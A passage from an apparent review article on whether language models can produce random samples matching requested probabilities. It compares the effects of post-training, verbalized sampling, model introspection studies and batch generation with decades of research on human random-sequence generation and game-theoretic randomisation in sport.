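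For Qwen2.5, the mean TV distance rose at each step, from 0.20 with none of the tuning update applied to 0.46 with the full update and 0.52 at 1.25 times the update. Over the same range, the average probability of the model's most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. For OLMo-2, an open model with every training stage released, the TV distance barely changed over the first quarter of the update, then rose from 0.23 to 0.32 at the full update and 0.41 beyond it. With matching prompts, tuning raises Qwen's TV distance by 0.26, compared with 0.34 in the table, so prompt format explains some of the original difference but not most of it.

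Across the released stages of OLMo-2, the error grew with each stage of training after the base model. The base model's mean TV distance was 0.24. It rose to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, and to 0.41 after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. It reached 0.44 after a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage starts from the previous one, so these figures can't show what any stage would do alone.

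Extra training on text prediction did not have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model as the tuned Qwen2.5 and was trained to predict trillions more tokens of text. Its mean TV distance was 0.17, slightly better than the base model's.

Gu and colleagues found the same contrast in the logits of other models. They asked for a random digit from 0 to 9, switched reasoning off, and read the probabilities of the first token. OLMo3-7B-Think gave the digit 3 a probability of 69% and 7 a probability of 15%. Its base model gave every digit between 6% and 14%. The total variation distance from uniform is about 0.65 for OLMo3-7B-Think and 0.11 for its base model.

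Post-training may push probabilities toward 0 or 1 partly because most training rewards are assigned to one response at a time. If answer A has reward r(A), answer B has reward r(B), and the model gives A with probability p and B otherwise, the average reward is p·r(A) + (1 − p)·r(B). This is linear in p, so the best value of p is 0 or 1 unless the rewards are equal. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. The optimal logit gap between A and B is then the starting gap plus (r(A) − r(B))/β. With a β of 0.05, a reward difference of 0.5 adds 10 nats to the gap.

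*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that optimising a reward concentrates probability on preferred responses without a matching gain in accuracy. But rewards can't be the full explanation, because Mistral's sampling got worse after tuning that its developers describe as supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning.

Tuned models may also settle on an answer before they write anything. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared a base and a tuned model on open prompts, such as asking the model to think of a food. The tuned model concentrated on fewer topics in every domain. When the researchers started its reply with text on a different topic, its next-token probabilities spread out, as expected if the model had already chosen a topic and the inserted text conflicted with it. Choosing early helps a model write a coherent essay,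 but it would be harmful for a coin flip, where the model has to leave the choice open until the decoder draws the token. The experiment didn't test requested probabilities, however.

One result seems to contradict this account. Abaskohi and colleagues compared three small tuned models with their base versions on the text and code tasks in their benchmark, and they write that tuning slightly raised the share of tasks passed when each model gave 100 answers to each. But in their detailed scores, two of the three appear to do worse after tuning. Qwen3.5 2B passed 16.6% of tasks before tuning and 13.3% after. Llama 3.2 1B passed 11.3% before tuning, and the two scores given for its tuned version are 2.8% and 6.5%. For Ministral 3B, the difference is only about one percentage point, and its direction differs between tables.

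Even on this reading, the effect for Qwen and Ministral is much smaller than the one Jang and colleagues found. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. Many of the benchmark's prompts describe a process or show a program, so the model has to work out the distribution before it can sample from it. Tuning can help with that step. It also reduces impossible values, which Abaskohi and colleagues saw more often from the base models. Jang and colleagues' targets were short lists of options with stated probabilities, so there was little to work out, and their base models had examples to follow. Tuning can therefore help a model understand the task while also narrowing its answers, and the net effect depends on how hard the task is to understand.

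### The gap between describing and sampling

The same tuned models can often state a distribution accurately. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the probabilities for their five targets, then used ordinary software to make 200 draws from those probabilities. The average TV distance was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when GPT-4o gave one answer per call. A perfect sampler would average about 0.04 on these targets with 200 draws, so the 0.03 is no more than sampling noise would produce.

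GPT-4o's success is not very surprising, because it only had to copy the probabilities from the prompt. Copying "0.70" requires the model to put nearly all its probability on the correct token at each step, whereas drawing A 70% of the time requires it to give A a probability of 0.70 at the point of choice. A model can therefore describe a distribution perfectly even if all its token choices are close to certain.

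*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could recognize a coin's probability from its flips. The researchers generated 100 flips at each of 11 probabilities from 0 to 1. They then paired every set of flips with every probability and asked the model whether the flips came from a coin with that probability. The model judged these pairings well but was poor at producing flips at the same 11 probabilities.

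Opinion surveys are a harder test, because the prompt doesn't supply the answer. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate how the American public had answered each of 100 questions. Its estimates had an average TV distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 when it simulated respondents. Matching the simulated respondents to the actual ones didn't reduce the distance, which was 0.48. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were also more accurate when they estimated the results than when they simulated respondents.

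Poor knowledge of public opinion doesn't explain the bad simulations. Across questions, the error in GPT-4o's descriptions of public opinion was almost uncorrelated with the error in its simulated answers. Even on the 25 questions where its descriptions were worst, their error was smaller than that of the simulated answers (0.34 against 0.49).

### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling uses this gap by having a model list several possible answers with a probability for each, after which a program draws from the list. On the opinion questions, verbalized sampling had an average TV distance of 0.23, which Jang and colleagues found was not significantly different from the result of their own request for a distribution.

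The method works only if the written probabilities are right, and a small model can get them wrong even when it correctly identifies the distribution. In tests by Arabi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct named the distribution family and its parameters correctly for at least 90% of the targets in five of six common families. But a model that has identified the distribution still has to calculate the probability of each outcome. For a binomial distribution with 8 trials and a success probability of 0.3, for example, the probability of exactly two successes is 28 × 0.3² × 0.7⁶, or about 0.30.

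Arabi and colleagues asked the model to list five outcomes with their probabilities for each of 100 targets from other families. Most lists were unusable, and the machine-readable ones had a median TV distance of 0.71. Some of this error may come from the limit of five outcomes, which is too few for many distributions. With one list per target, the method did much worse than asking the model for draws directly. The best version pooled ten lists per target and reduced the median excess TV from 0.59 to 0.52.

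This poor result comes from one very small model and shouldn't count heavily against the method. As Arabi and colleagues note, the method's inventors tested it on leading commercial models and on open models with at least 70 billion parameters, and reported larger gains for larger models. The inventors also focused mostly on variety and on distributions that a model had already learned, such as how often an answer occurs in its training text. The only distribution they specified in an instruction was that of a fair die.

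Verbalized sampling may be enough for someone who needs simulated data. It is weaker evidence of control, because the program makes the random choice. If the model had to pick one item from its own list, the original problem would return.

### Do models have information about their own probabilities?

A model may be able to describe the distribution a prompt asks for without being able to describe the distribution of its own answers. For example, a model that always answers 42 when asked for a uniformly random number may be unable to report that it does so. If it had that information, it might be able to compensate.

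Some experiments suggest that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models fine-tuned to predict the same behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger.

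*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines quantities closer to the ones at issue here. Researchers fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for different attributes, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 and 0.50 in two tests. Models without the fine-tuning couldn't guess the weights. But fine-tuning may have taught the models facts about their preferences, which they then recalled, so the result doesn't show that models observe their decisions as they make them.

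*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Song and colleagues that compared models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. A model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

Models' reports of their own sampling temperature have a similar weakness. An earlier study had found that a model could correctly identify its temperature after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested this by comparing a model's report with the guess of another model that saw only the prompt and the sentence. According to Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the model that had written the sentence did no better. Its reports followed the style of the text. After being asked for a "crazy" sentence,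 it generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting.

None of these studies asked a model how often it would give each answer over many calls and then tested whether it could change those rates. Knowing its rates better might not be enough for a model to correct them, since GPT-4o hardly improved when Jang and colleagues told it how skewed its past answers had been.

### Can models adjust their internal state?

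To compensate for a bias, a model also needs some way to change the computation that produces its logits. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) looked for this kind of control in activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. It adapted neurofeedback from neuroscience, in which people see a signal from their own brain and learn to change it. The models received sentences with labels computed from their activations, then had to produce a new sentence that matched a given label. They succeeded, and the paper concluded that they could control their activations.

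Aoki and colleagues objected that the models could have done this by imitating the wording of the examples. A kind sentence produces activations typical of kind sentences, whether or not the model has any access to them. They therefore had four open models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn gave them a score computed from their activations. The models had to raise the score without changing the text. The scores drifted upwards even when the feedback was random. Where real feedback made a difference, the effect was small and varied between models and datasets.

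*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, found slightly more control. When the sentence was held fixed, three of ten open models moved their scores in the requested direction, by at most about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

So a few models have slight control over some internal quantities, but these experiments don't show whether that control extends to output probabilities. They scored activations while the model processed a fixed sentence, and did not test whether a model could widen or narrow the gap in probability between two possible answers. The 2025 study listed logits among the things future work should examine.

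Models contain components that affect the entropy, or spread, of their next-token distributions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studied one kind, "entropy neurons", in GPT-2 Small, an early base model. These neurons write strongly into the model's internal state, but mostly in directions that have little direct effect on which token the logits favour. The model rescales its internal state to a standard size before computing the logits, so a large contribution from an entropy neuron shrinks everything else and moves the logits closer together.

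This works much like a temperature setting inside the model, since halving all the logits is equivalent to doubling the temperature. Like temperature, it could narrow a gap that is too wide, but it couldn't make tails more likely than heads if the logits ranked heads higher. The study also doesn't show that a model can use these neurons to follow an instruction. For a 70/30 request, the neurons would have to respond to the number in the prompt and shrink a 14-nat gap about seventeenfold, which would take far more precision than making a prediction generally more or less confident.

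## How well people produce random sequences

Psychologists have been asking people to produce random sequences since at least the early 1950s, and their results are a baseline for judging models. In the usual task, a participant calls out digits, or heads and tails, as if drawing slips from a hat and replacing each one before the next draw. A metronome or a flashing light often sets the pace.

Wagenaar (1972), in *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects*, reviewed 15 experiments in which people tried to produce random sequences. All but one found systematic departures from randomness. In the exception, participants stamped X or O on cards. Wagenaar suspected that bored participants kept using the stamp they were holding, which would have cancelled out a tendency to switch too often.

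The most common finding was that people asked to imitate a coin switch between heads and tails too often, so their runs of identical results are too short. A fair coin tossed 100 times will produce a run of six or more identical results about four times in five, but such a run looks suspicious to most people. Some researchers in Wagenaar's review also thought that people try to balance the numbers of heads and tails within short stretches. A fair coin splits ten tosses exactly 5–5 only about a quarter of the time.

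The experiments had few other findings in common. Some found that a faster pace made people less random, and others found the opposite. The number of options ranged from 2 to 26, the pace ranged from four answers a second to one every four seconds, and no two experiments differed in only one respect.

### Measuring the departures

A sequence can contain each item at the right frequency and still be predictable, so no single measure can show that it is random. Towse and Neil (1998) therefore collected more than a dozen measures in one computer program, described in *Analyzing human random generation behavior*.

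One of the simplest measures of randomness is the number of turning points, the places where a sequence of numbers stops rising and starts falling, or the reverse. In the sequence 5, 3, 4, 6, 2, 8, 9, 7, the turning points are 3, 6, 2 and 9. Three different numbers can appear in six orders, and in four of those the second number is the highest or the lowest. A random sequence of n numbers should therefore have about ⅔(n − 2) turning points, ignoring repeats. For eight numbers that is 4, the same as in the sequence above. The sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 6 has only one turning point, at 8, where about 2.7 are expected. A long sequence with few turning points suggests that the person is counting up or down.

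Redundancy measures how unevenly someone uses the options. If H is the information per answer in bits, calculated from how often each option appears, and there are a options, then

R = 100 × (1 − H / log₂ a).

A sequence with seven heads and three tails has an H of 0.88 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two options, so its redundancy is 12%. Strict alternation between heads and tails is predictable but has a redundancy of 0%, so researchers also apply the same idea to pairs of successive answers.

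The coupon score is the average number of answers a person takes to use every option. Someone who works through the numbers 1 to 5 without repeating any gets the minimum score of 5. A random sequence of these numbers takes about 11.4 answers on average, so a score too far below that shows that the person used the numbers too evenly.

A person can do well on some of these measures and poorly on others. Towse and Neil analysed written sequences from 93 people and found four largely separate components of randomness: how equally people used the numbers, how often they repeated a number after a short gap, how often they did so after a longer gap, and how much they relied on familiar strings such as 3, 4, 5.

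*Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum* (Castillo, León-Villagrá et al., 2024) measured several of these biases in the same people. In one experiment, 20 participants called out random heights of British adults for five minutes at a time. In another, 40 participants memorised seven meaningless syllables, arranged in a row or a small grid, and then called them out at random. The researchers compared each sequence with 10,000 random shuffles of itself, which preserve how often each item appears but destroy the original order.

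| Share of steps | Heights, people | Heights, reshuffled | Syllables, people | Syllables, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate repeats | 1.5% | 4.3% | 4% | 15% |
| Moves to a neighbouring item | 22% | 7% | 46% | 29% |
| Changes of direction | 47% | 65% | 66% | 70% |

The syllable figures for neighbouring items come only from people who learned the syllables in a row. Among people who learned them in a grid, moves to neighbours were about as common as expected by chance.

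Avoiding repeats is consistent with both the low rate of direction changes in number sequences and the excess of alternations in coin sequences. A person who doesn't repeat must alternate when there are only two options, but can keep counting upward when there are many numbers.

### Why people get it wrong

People may produce biased sequences because they have a mistaken idea of what randomness looks like. If so, they should also fail to recognise random sequences, and Wagenaar argued that every study of random generation should test this. The few researchers who had done so got conflicting results. Two reported that people could pick out the random sequences, although one had used alternatives that were obviously not random. Three others, including Wagenaar, found that people generally could not, and that they preferred sequences with too many alternations. A mistaken idea of randomness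 therefore probably explains some of the bias.

It can't explain why other mental work makes people's sequences less random. Baddeley, Duncan and Emslie (1992), in *The Central Executive Component of Working Memory*, asked 14 people to press ten keys in random order, once a second, sometimes while doing a second task. They measured the redundancy of successive pairs of key presses. Counting aloud from 1 to 10 had no effect. Calling out random numbers raised redundancy by about 6 percentage points, and naming as many members of a category as possible raised it by about 8. In earlier experiments, tripling the speed of the key presses had raised it by about 3 points.

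Speech alone can't account for the interference, because counting and calling out random numbers both involve saying a number every second. Baddeley and colleagues attributed it to the central executive, a proposed control system in working memory, which holds information in current use. On this account, calling out random numbers requires a person to keep producing something new and hold back the habitual next answer, such as 4 after 3. Naming members of a category makes similar demands.

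Baddeley, Emslie and colleagues (1998) later tested this explanation in *Random generation and the executive control of working memory*. They found that repeatedly switching between categories also made key presses less random, even though the switches were predictable and required little memory. Remembering a list of items interfered too, and longer lists interfered more.

The role of memory for earlier answers is less clear. One early theory held that people fail because they can't remember enough answers to keep track of all the combinations they have used. Another held that people fail because they remember earlier answers at all, since a truly random choice doesn't depend on them. It could help to compare people who write their answers on a page, where they can see them all, with people who speak and have to remember them, but Wagenaar found no experiment that had isolated this difference.

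### Local sampling with momentum

Castillo and colleagues proposed that people produce random sequences with the same mental process they use to reason about uncertain quantities. In local sampling, a person starts from the current item, considers a nearby one, and then either moves to it or stays. In the simplest version, the chance of moving is

min(1, p(new) / p(current)),

where p is how common each value is in the distribution the person has in mind. Someone who has just said a height of 176 cm may consider 190 cm, but will usually reject it, because such tall people are much rarer. Over a long sequence, this process gives each value about as often as it should, but successive values are too close together.

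People tend to keep going in the same direction, which small steps alone would not explain. Near the middle of the range, where there is equal room to go up or down, a local sampler without momentum changes direction about half the time. In the heights experiment, people changed direction only 41% of the time. Castillo and colleagues therefore added momentum, so that each step tends to continue in the direction of the last.

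They compared local sampling with a model in which people switch between learned routines, such as counting up in twos. Local sampling best explained 14 of the 20 participants when they tried to make all heights equally likely, and 15 when they tried to reproduce the real distribution of heights. For syllables learned in a row, however, the routines model was best for 19 of 20 people, partly because local sampling produces too many repeats. That comparison favored the routines model because it assumed people could develop routines for syllables they had learned only minutes earlier.

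The heights experiment is also a rough test of control, because the same people produced heights for two target distributions. Most gave flatter distributions when told that all heights were equally likely and more bell-shaped ones when told to match the population, although nobody had shown them the real figures. Several gave bell-shaped distributions both times. The experiment shows that people can move a distribution in the requested direction, but it didn't test whether they could hit a stated percentage such as 70%.

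### Feedback and competition

People can learn to produce much more random sequences by practicing with feedback. In experiments that Allen Neuringer published in 1986, participants repeatedly chose between two responses and saw graphs of their statistical performance after every 100 choices. Their sequences eventually matched computer-generated random numbers on the measures used for feedback, according to Towse and Neil. The sequences could still have contained patterns that those measures missed.

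Neuringer argued that reinforcement can directly strengthen variability and that people and animals have some internal source of randomness. Nergaard and Holth (2020) dispute this in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, pointing out that Neuringer's participants received coaching as well as scores. In the first experiment, the experimenter continually suggested ways to pass the current test. In the second, the experimenter gave less instruction but still explained the criteria and how different patterns would affect the results. The participants may therefore have learned to correct specific faults.

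Animal experiments give some support to the idea that memory makes sequences less random. Nergaard and Holth describe a study in which pigeons got food if a sequence of four pecks on two keys differed from their previous two sequences. Fewer than 32% of sequences qualified when the pigeons could peck freely, compared with about 75% when they had to pause for two seconds after each peck. A random sequence would qualify about 88% of the time, since there are 16 possible sequences and (15/16)² is 0.88. Neuringer proposes that the pause makes earlier pecks harder to remember. Nergaard and Holth suggest instead that the pause breaks up repeated patterns, and that the birds then try others because repetition earns no food.

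Competition gives people a reason to be unpredictable even when nobody tells them to be random. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A player who alternates 60% of the time will lose about 60% of rounds to an opponent who has noticed. Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu studied this game in 1992. *Subjective randomization in one‐and two‐person games* (Budescu and Rapoport, 1994) followed with two more experiments comparing sequences that people produce alone and against an opponent. Castillo and colleagues summarise the wider finding that people are more random in such games, though greater effort could be part of the reason.

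In *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* (2019), people used regularities in the game after a win, but chose almost randomly for a short time after a single loss. They seemed to stop relying on what they had learned when it stopped working, which is consistent with the idea that setting memory aside makes choices less predictable.

### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

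Professional athletes have years of practice and strong incentives, so economists have tested whether they randomise better than participants in laboratory experiments. Game theory predicts that a player should mix the options so that each succeeds equally often, since otherwise the player could gain by choosing the more successful option more often. The order of the choices should also be unpredictable.

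The calculation is unusually clear for penalty kicks. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003) analysed 1,417 kicks from professional football in *Professionals Play Minimax*. The table gives the share of kicks that scored. A kicker's natural side is the side that is easier to kick to with their preferred foot.

| | Goalkeeper dives to the other side | Goalkeeper dives to the natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the other side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
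| Kick to the natural side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

Suppose that kickers aim for the weaker side with probability k. The goalkeeper has nothing to gain from favouring either side when

58.3k + 92.9(1 − k) = 95.0k + 69.9(1 − k),

which gives a k of about 38.5%. The kickers' actual rate was 40.0%. The same calculation says that goalkeepers should dive to the weaker side 42.0% of the time, and they did so 42.3% of the time.

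Palacios-Huerta also found no significant dependence between a player's successive choices. But many of the players had only a few dozen recorded kicks, too few to rule out a moderate bias. If a player used both sides equally but switched sides 60% of the time, a test on 30 kicks at the usual 5% level would detect the bias less than one time in five.

The evidence from tennis is more mixed. Mark Walker and John Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, studied serves to the left and right in ten matches between top players. Servers won about equally often on each side, as the theory predicts, but they switched direction too often for their serves to be random. Shih-Hsun Hsu, Chen-Ying Huang and Cheng-Tao Tang (2007) tested a wider set of matches and did not find this excess switching. The two sports may differ because a tennis player serves again within a minute or so, whereas a footballer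 may wait weeks for the next penalty and remember the last one less vividly.

Researchers also disagree about whether athletes keep this skill outside their sport. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) reported that professional footballers played close to the theoretical optimum in a laboratory card game. Wooders (2010) reanalysed the data and found that footballers who had used a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to use it too rarely in the second. Their totals looked right partly because these errors cancelled. Students came closer to random play in this respect.

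### Individual patterns

People's biases differ, and averages can hide the differences. Shteingart and Loewenstein (2016), in *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation*, studied long sequences of choices between two options. In the group average, a person's most recent choice seemed to have surprisingly little influence on the next one. Recent choices did influence individuals, but in different ways, so the effects largely cancelled out.

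These differences can be distinctive enough to help identify someone. In *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, Marc-André Schulz and colleagues (2012) had 20 people each produce two sequences of 300 digits from 1 to 9. A program predicted each digit from the previous seven and was right 27% of the time on average, compared with 11% by chance. Given two sequences from one person and one from somebody else, it picked out the other person's sequence in up to 88% of cases, compared with 33% by chance. This task is much easier than finding one person among thousands.

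### A fair comparison with models

Independent calls to a model have no close equivalent in this research. A person who has just said 7 remembers it and will probably avoid saying it again, and an experimenter can't erase that memory before asking for another number. A model can't see its answers from other independent calls, so it can't use them to avoid repeats. Asking many people for one number each would remove the effect of memory, but it would measure how answers vary between people rather than how randomly any one person chooses.

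Batch generation, in which a model can see its earlier answers, is the fairer comparison with people. Even then, the model can see the whole list, as a person writing on a page can, while most people in the spoken task can remember only their last few answers.

People and models also tend to err in opposite directions when the options have unequal probabilities. Castillo and colleagues note that people trying to win rewards often choose each option about as often as it is rewarded, even though they would win more by always choosing the best one. Many models instead always give the likelier answer, even when the instruction asks for a mixture.

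## Sequences in which the model sees its earlier outputs

A model that can see its earlier answers can correct an imbalance without any randomness. Suppose a model must produce 70% heads and 30% tails, and always gives whichever side is further behind its target, with heads winning ties. It starts with heads. The targets for two flips are 1.4 heads and 0.6 tails, so heads is 0.4 short and tails is 0.6 short, and the model gives tails. The first ten flips are H T H H H T H H T H, which is seven heads and three tails. Both sides are then level with their targets, so the same ten flips repeat.

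Real models are less rigid than this, but they use their earlier answers. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models each question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a single conversation. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o answered 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations, but gave each digit about 10% of the time in a single conversation. On random questions with four options, the average share of its favourite answer fell from 77% to 29%, close to the correct 25%.

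The instruction was only to choose randomly each time, with no mention of balanced totals. When the question was about a preference instead, the favourite's share fell much less, from 89% to 68%. How much GPT-4o varies its answers therefore depends on the question, and it doesn't simply rotate through the options whenever it can see its past answers.

### Compensation in the second answer

Models can begin to correct for their earlier outputs by the second answer. Yang and Zhang asked models for two answers in one response, each of which should be "1" with probability p. As in single calls, the first answer switched abruptly from mostly "0" to mostly "1" at p = 50%. When p was 49%, the models tended to answer "0" and then "1", and just above 50% they tended to answer "1" and then "0". In both cases, half of the answers are "1", which is very close to the requested proportion.

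Yang and Zhang score the average response from 0 (a perfect match to the requested probabilities) to 1 (a complete step). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.50 with two answers per response, 0.25 with three and 0.14 with ten.

However, the lists varied less than random lists would. Yang and Zhang collected 1,000 lists of ten answers from each of five models, where each answer should have had a 15% chance of being "1". About 20% of random lists would contain no "1", 35% exactly one, 28% two, and 18% three or more. Four of the models usually gave exactly one "1" per list, and Qwen 3 gave none in 98.8% of its lists.

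A list of ten with exactly one "1" has a rate of 10%. To average 15%, a model could put one "1" in half of its lists and two in the other half. But it can't see its other lists when it writes each one, so it would have to choose between one and two at random, which is the original problem again.

A user who needs independent answers could request many lists and have a program pick one item at random from each. The picks would be independent because they come from separate lists. Yang and Zhang doubt that this would work, partly because the lists vary so little, but that wouldn't matter if each list supplied only one item. The remaining error would be in the average rate. This method wastes the rest of each list, though, and the program would make part of the random choice.

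### A thousand samples at once or one at a time

Zhao and colleagues compared batches with separate requests on a much larger scale, using 11 models, 15 distributions and 1,000 samples with each method. A correct sampler would pass about 99% of their tests. The table separates the three simplest distributions (a 70/30 coin, a uniform distribution and a bell curve) from the other twelve.

| Model | Batch passes, 3 simplest | Batch passes, other 12 | Batch pass rate | Separate requests, pass rate |
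|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 3 | 40% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1 | 2 | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 0 | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 0 | 13% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 1 | 13% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 0 | 7% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 0 | 7% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 | 1 | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

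In separate requests, only Llama 4 Scout passed any test, and it passed only on the 70/30 coin. Eight of the other models missed that target by about 0.3, which is roughly how far off they would be if they always gave the same side. In batches, no model missed it by more than 0.16.

Seeing earlier samples helped mainly with simple targets. On the three simplest distributions, all 11 models were closer to the target in batches than in separate requests, as measured by the average Wasserstein-1 distance. On the eight most complex, five of the models were further away in batches. One likely reason is that correcting an imbalance requires working out the right proportions. This is easy for a coin, but a complex distribution requires working out how many samples belong in each range.

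Correction also didn't replace the decoder's randomness. GPT-4o's batches passed none of the 15 tests at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.5, six at 1, and four at 1.2, where the output for three other distributions was unreadable.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of samples from 50 to 2,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. Samples generated in batches moved closer to the target at first, then drifted away as the lists grew past 1,000. The researchers attribute this to early self-correction followed by accumulating error. But the distance from the target also rose slowly in separate requests, where the number of calls can't affect any single answer, so something other than list length may explain part of the rise.

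The same problem appeared in more practical tasks, in which six of the models answered each request separately. Zhao and colleagues asked for 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, with the correct answers spread evenly over A to D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A, while GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D. A model that writes each question in a separate call can't see its earlier questions, so it can't check the spread and correct it. In another task, the models had to describe people whose coats were equally likely to be any of seven colours, and Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

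### Full history or only the last answer

Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for random digits from 0 to 9 in a series of calls, and included either all its earlier answers or only the last one in each prompt. The digits came out in roughly equal numbers when the model saw the full history, but some were far too common when it saw only the last answer.

They also measured autocorrelation, the correlation between each answer and the one a fixed number of places earlier. For random digits, it should be close to zero at every distance. When the model saw its full history, the autocorrelation was slightly negative at distances of one to ten, so the model tended to move away from its recent answers. When it saw only its last answer, the autocorrelation was strong and alternated in sign from one distance to the next, because the model kept jumping between low digits (1 and 2) and 7. A model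 that sees only one earlier answer can avoid repeating it, but can't tell which digits it has used too rarely.

In one of the histories that Gu and colleagues print, the model balances its answers very strictly. The first ten answers contain every digit once, and so do the next ten. Random digits would do this about once in 7.6 million attempts. The first 200 answers contain no immediate repeats, although random digits would normally produce about 20. People also avoid repeats, but rarely this completely. Summaries of Gemini's reasoning describe the earlier answers as irrelevant to the new draw, so the explanation again doesn't match the behaviour.

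Showing the model all its earlier outputs didn't always correct the distribution. Gemini's samples from a bell curve improved but still had the wrong shape, and Qwen3-32B still favoured certain digits. The method is also slow because each call has to wait for the previous answer.

### How a predictable list passes a frequency test

Gu and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,024 digits in one response. It often gave the wrong number of digits, sometimes more than 10,000. The digits could be nearly uniform overall, but some lists became repetitive. One list starts with about 40 varied digits and then repeats 0, 3, 7, 1, 8, 2, 6, 5, 4, 9 to the end. Another ends by repeatedly counting from 0 to 9.

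Consider 1,000 digits that consist entirely of the first loop. Each digit appears exactly 100 times, so the chi-square statistic for the frequencies is 0, the best possible result. A test of successive pairs gives a very different answer. There are 100 possible pairs of digits, and each should appear about 10 times. If the last digit counts as being followed by the first, the loop contains ten pairs that appear 100 times each and 90 pairs that never appear. The chi-square statistic is

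10 × (100 − 10)² / 10 + 90 × (0 − 10)² / 10 = 8,100 + 900 = 9,000.

A random list would give about 100. The loop also has an autocorrelation of 1 at lag 10, since every digit equals the one ten places before it.

Zhao and colleagues tested how often values occurred but not their order, so a list that repeated itself could have passed. Their batch pass rates therefore can't show how many of the successful lists were random.

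A model can't balance the first item in a list against earlier ones. When Gu and colleagues compared the first digits of many lists, Gemini again favoured particular digits. Its lists of numbers drawn from the bell curve always started within a very narrow range.

### Coin flips by models and people

In studies, older models controlled the average of a sequence fairly well. For *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2024), Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues asked OpenAI models to flip a weighted coin, using 13 probabilities of tails from 5% to 95%. They collected 200 sequences at each probability and kept up to 50 flips per sequence. For GPT-4 and one version of GPT-3.5, the average share of tails followed the requested probability. But the share varied too little between sequences, and the GPT-3.5 model avoided long runs of the same result.

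A simple rule with a memory of five flips reproduced part of both patterns. If p is the requested probability of tails, the rule sets the probability that the next flip is tails to

2p − (share of tails in the last five flips),

with results below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. For a target of 60% tails, four tails in the last five flips reduce the probability of another to 40%, while two tails raise it to 80%. The rule doesn't explain everything. When the requested probability was exactly 50%, but not 49% or 51%, most sequences simply alternated between heads and tails.

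Bigelow and colleagues also put repeating patterns of flips in the prompt. As the pattern got longer, GPT-3.5 switched abruptly from producing random-looking flips to copying the pattern. Something similar could explain Gemini's loops, since a list that happens to repeat an order a few times gives the model a pattern to copy. This is only a guess, because the models and tasks were different.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, compared six models with data from people. They asked the models for 20 coin flips at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. More than 94% of the models' sequences started with heads, compared with about 80% of people's. Fair flips alternate half the time on average. Most models alternated about 70% of the time (about five of the seven chances in eight flips), even at the higher temperatures, while people alternate about 60% of the time.

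Most models' flips were also easier to predict than people's. Van Koevering and Kleinberg trained a regression to predict each flip from the previous seven. Its mean squared error would be 0.25 for a fair coin. The best predictions of people's flips have an error slightly above 0.24, and the error for most models was lower. GPT-3.5 came closest to people at high temperatures, but about 80% of its responses at temperatures of 1 and above were unusable, so this result describes only a small part of its output.

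These models date from 2023 and 2024. More recent studies by Yang and Zhang and by Gu and colleagues found the same tendency to over-balance, although they used different tasks and had no human participants.

The alternation probably doesn't come from memorised coin flips. Van Koevering and Kleinberg gave models the first 4 or 10 flips of sequences the models had produced earlier. The new continuations matched the originals in only about half the positions, as expected by chance. The researchers also found very few real coin-flip sequences in samples of common training text.

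Llama 3 alternated too often, 65% of the time, when its answer had spaces between the letters. Without spaces, the rate fell to 38%, which means the model repeated itself too often. A fixed, humanlike misconception about randomness should not reverse when the spaces are removed, so part of the model's resemblance to people may depend on how the answer is formatted.

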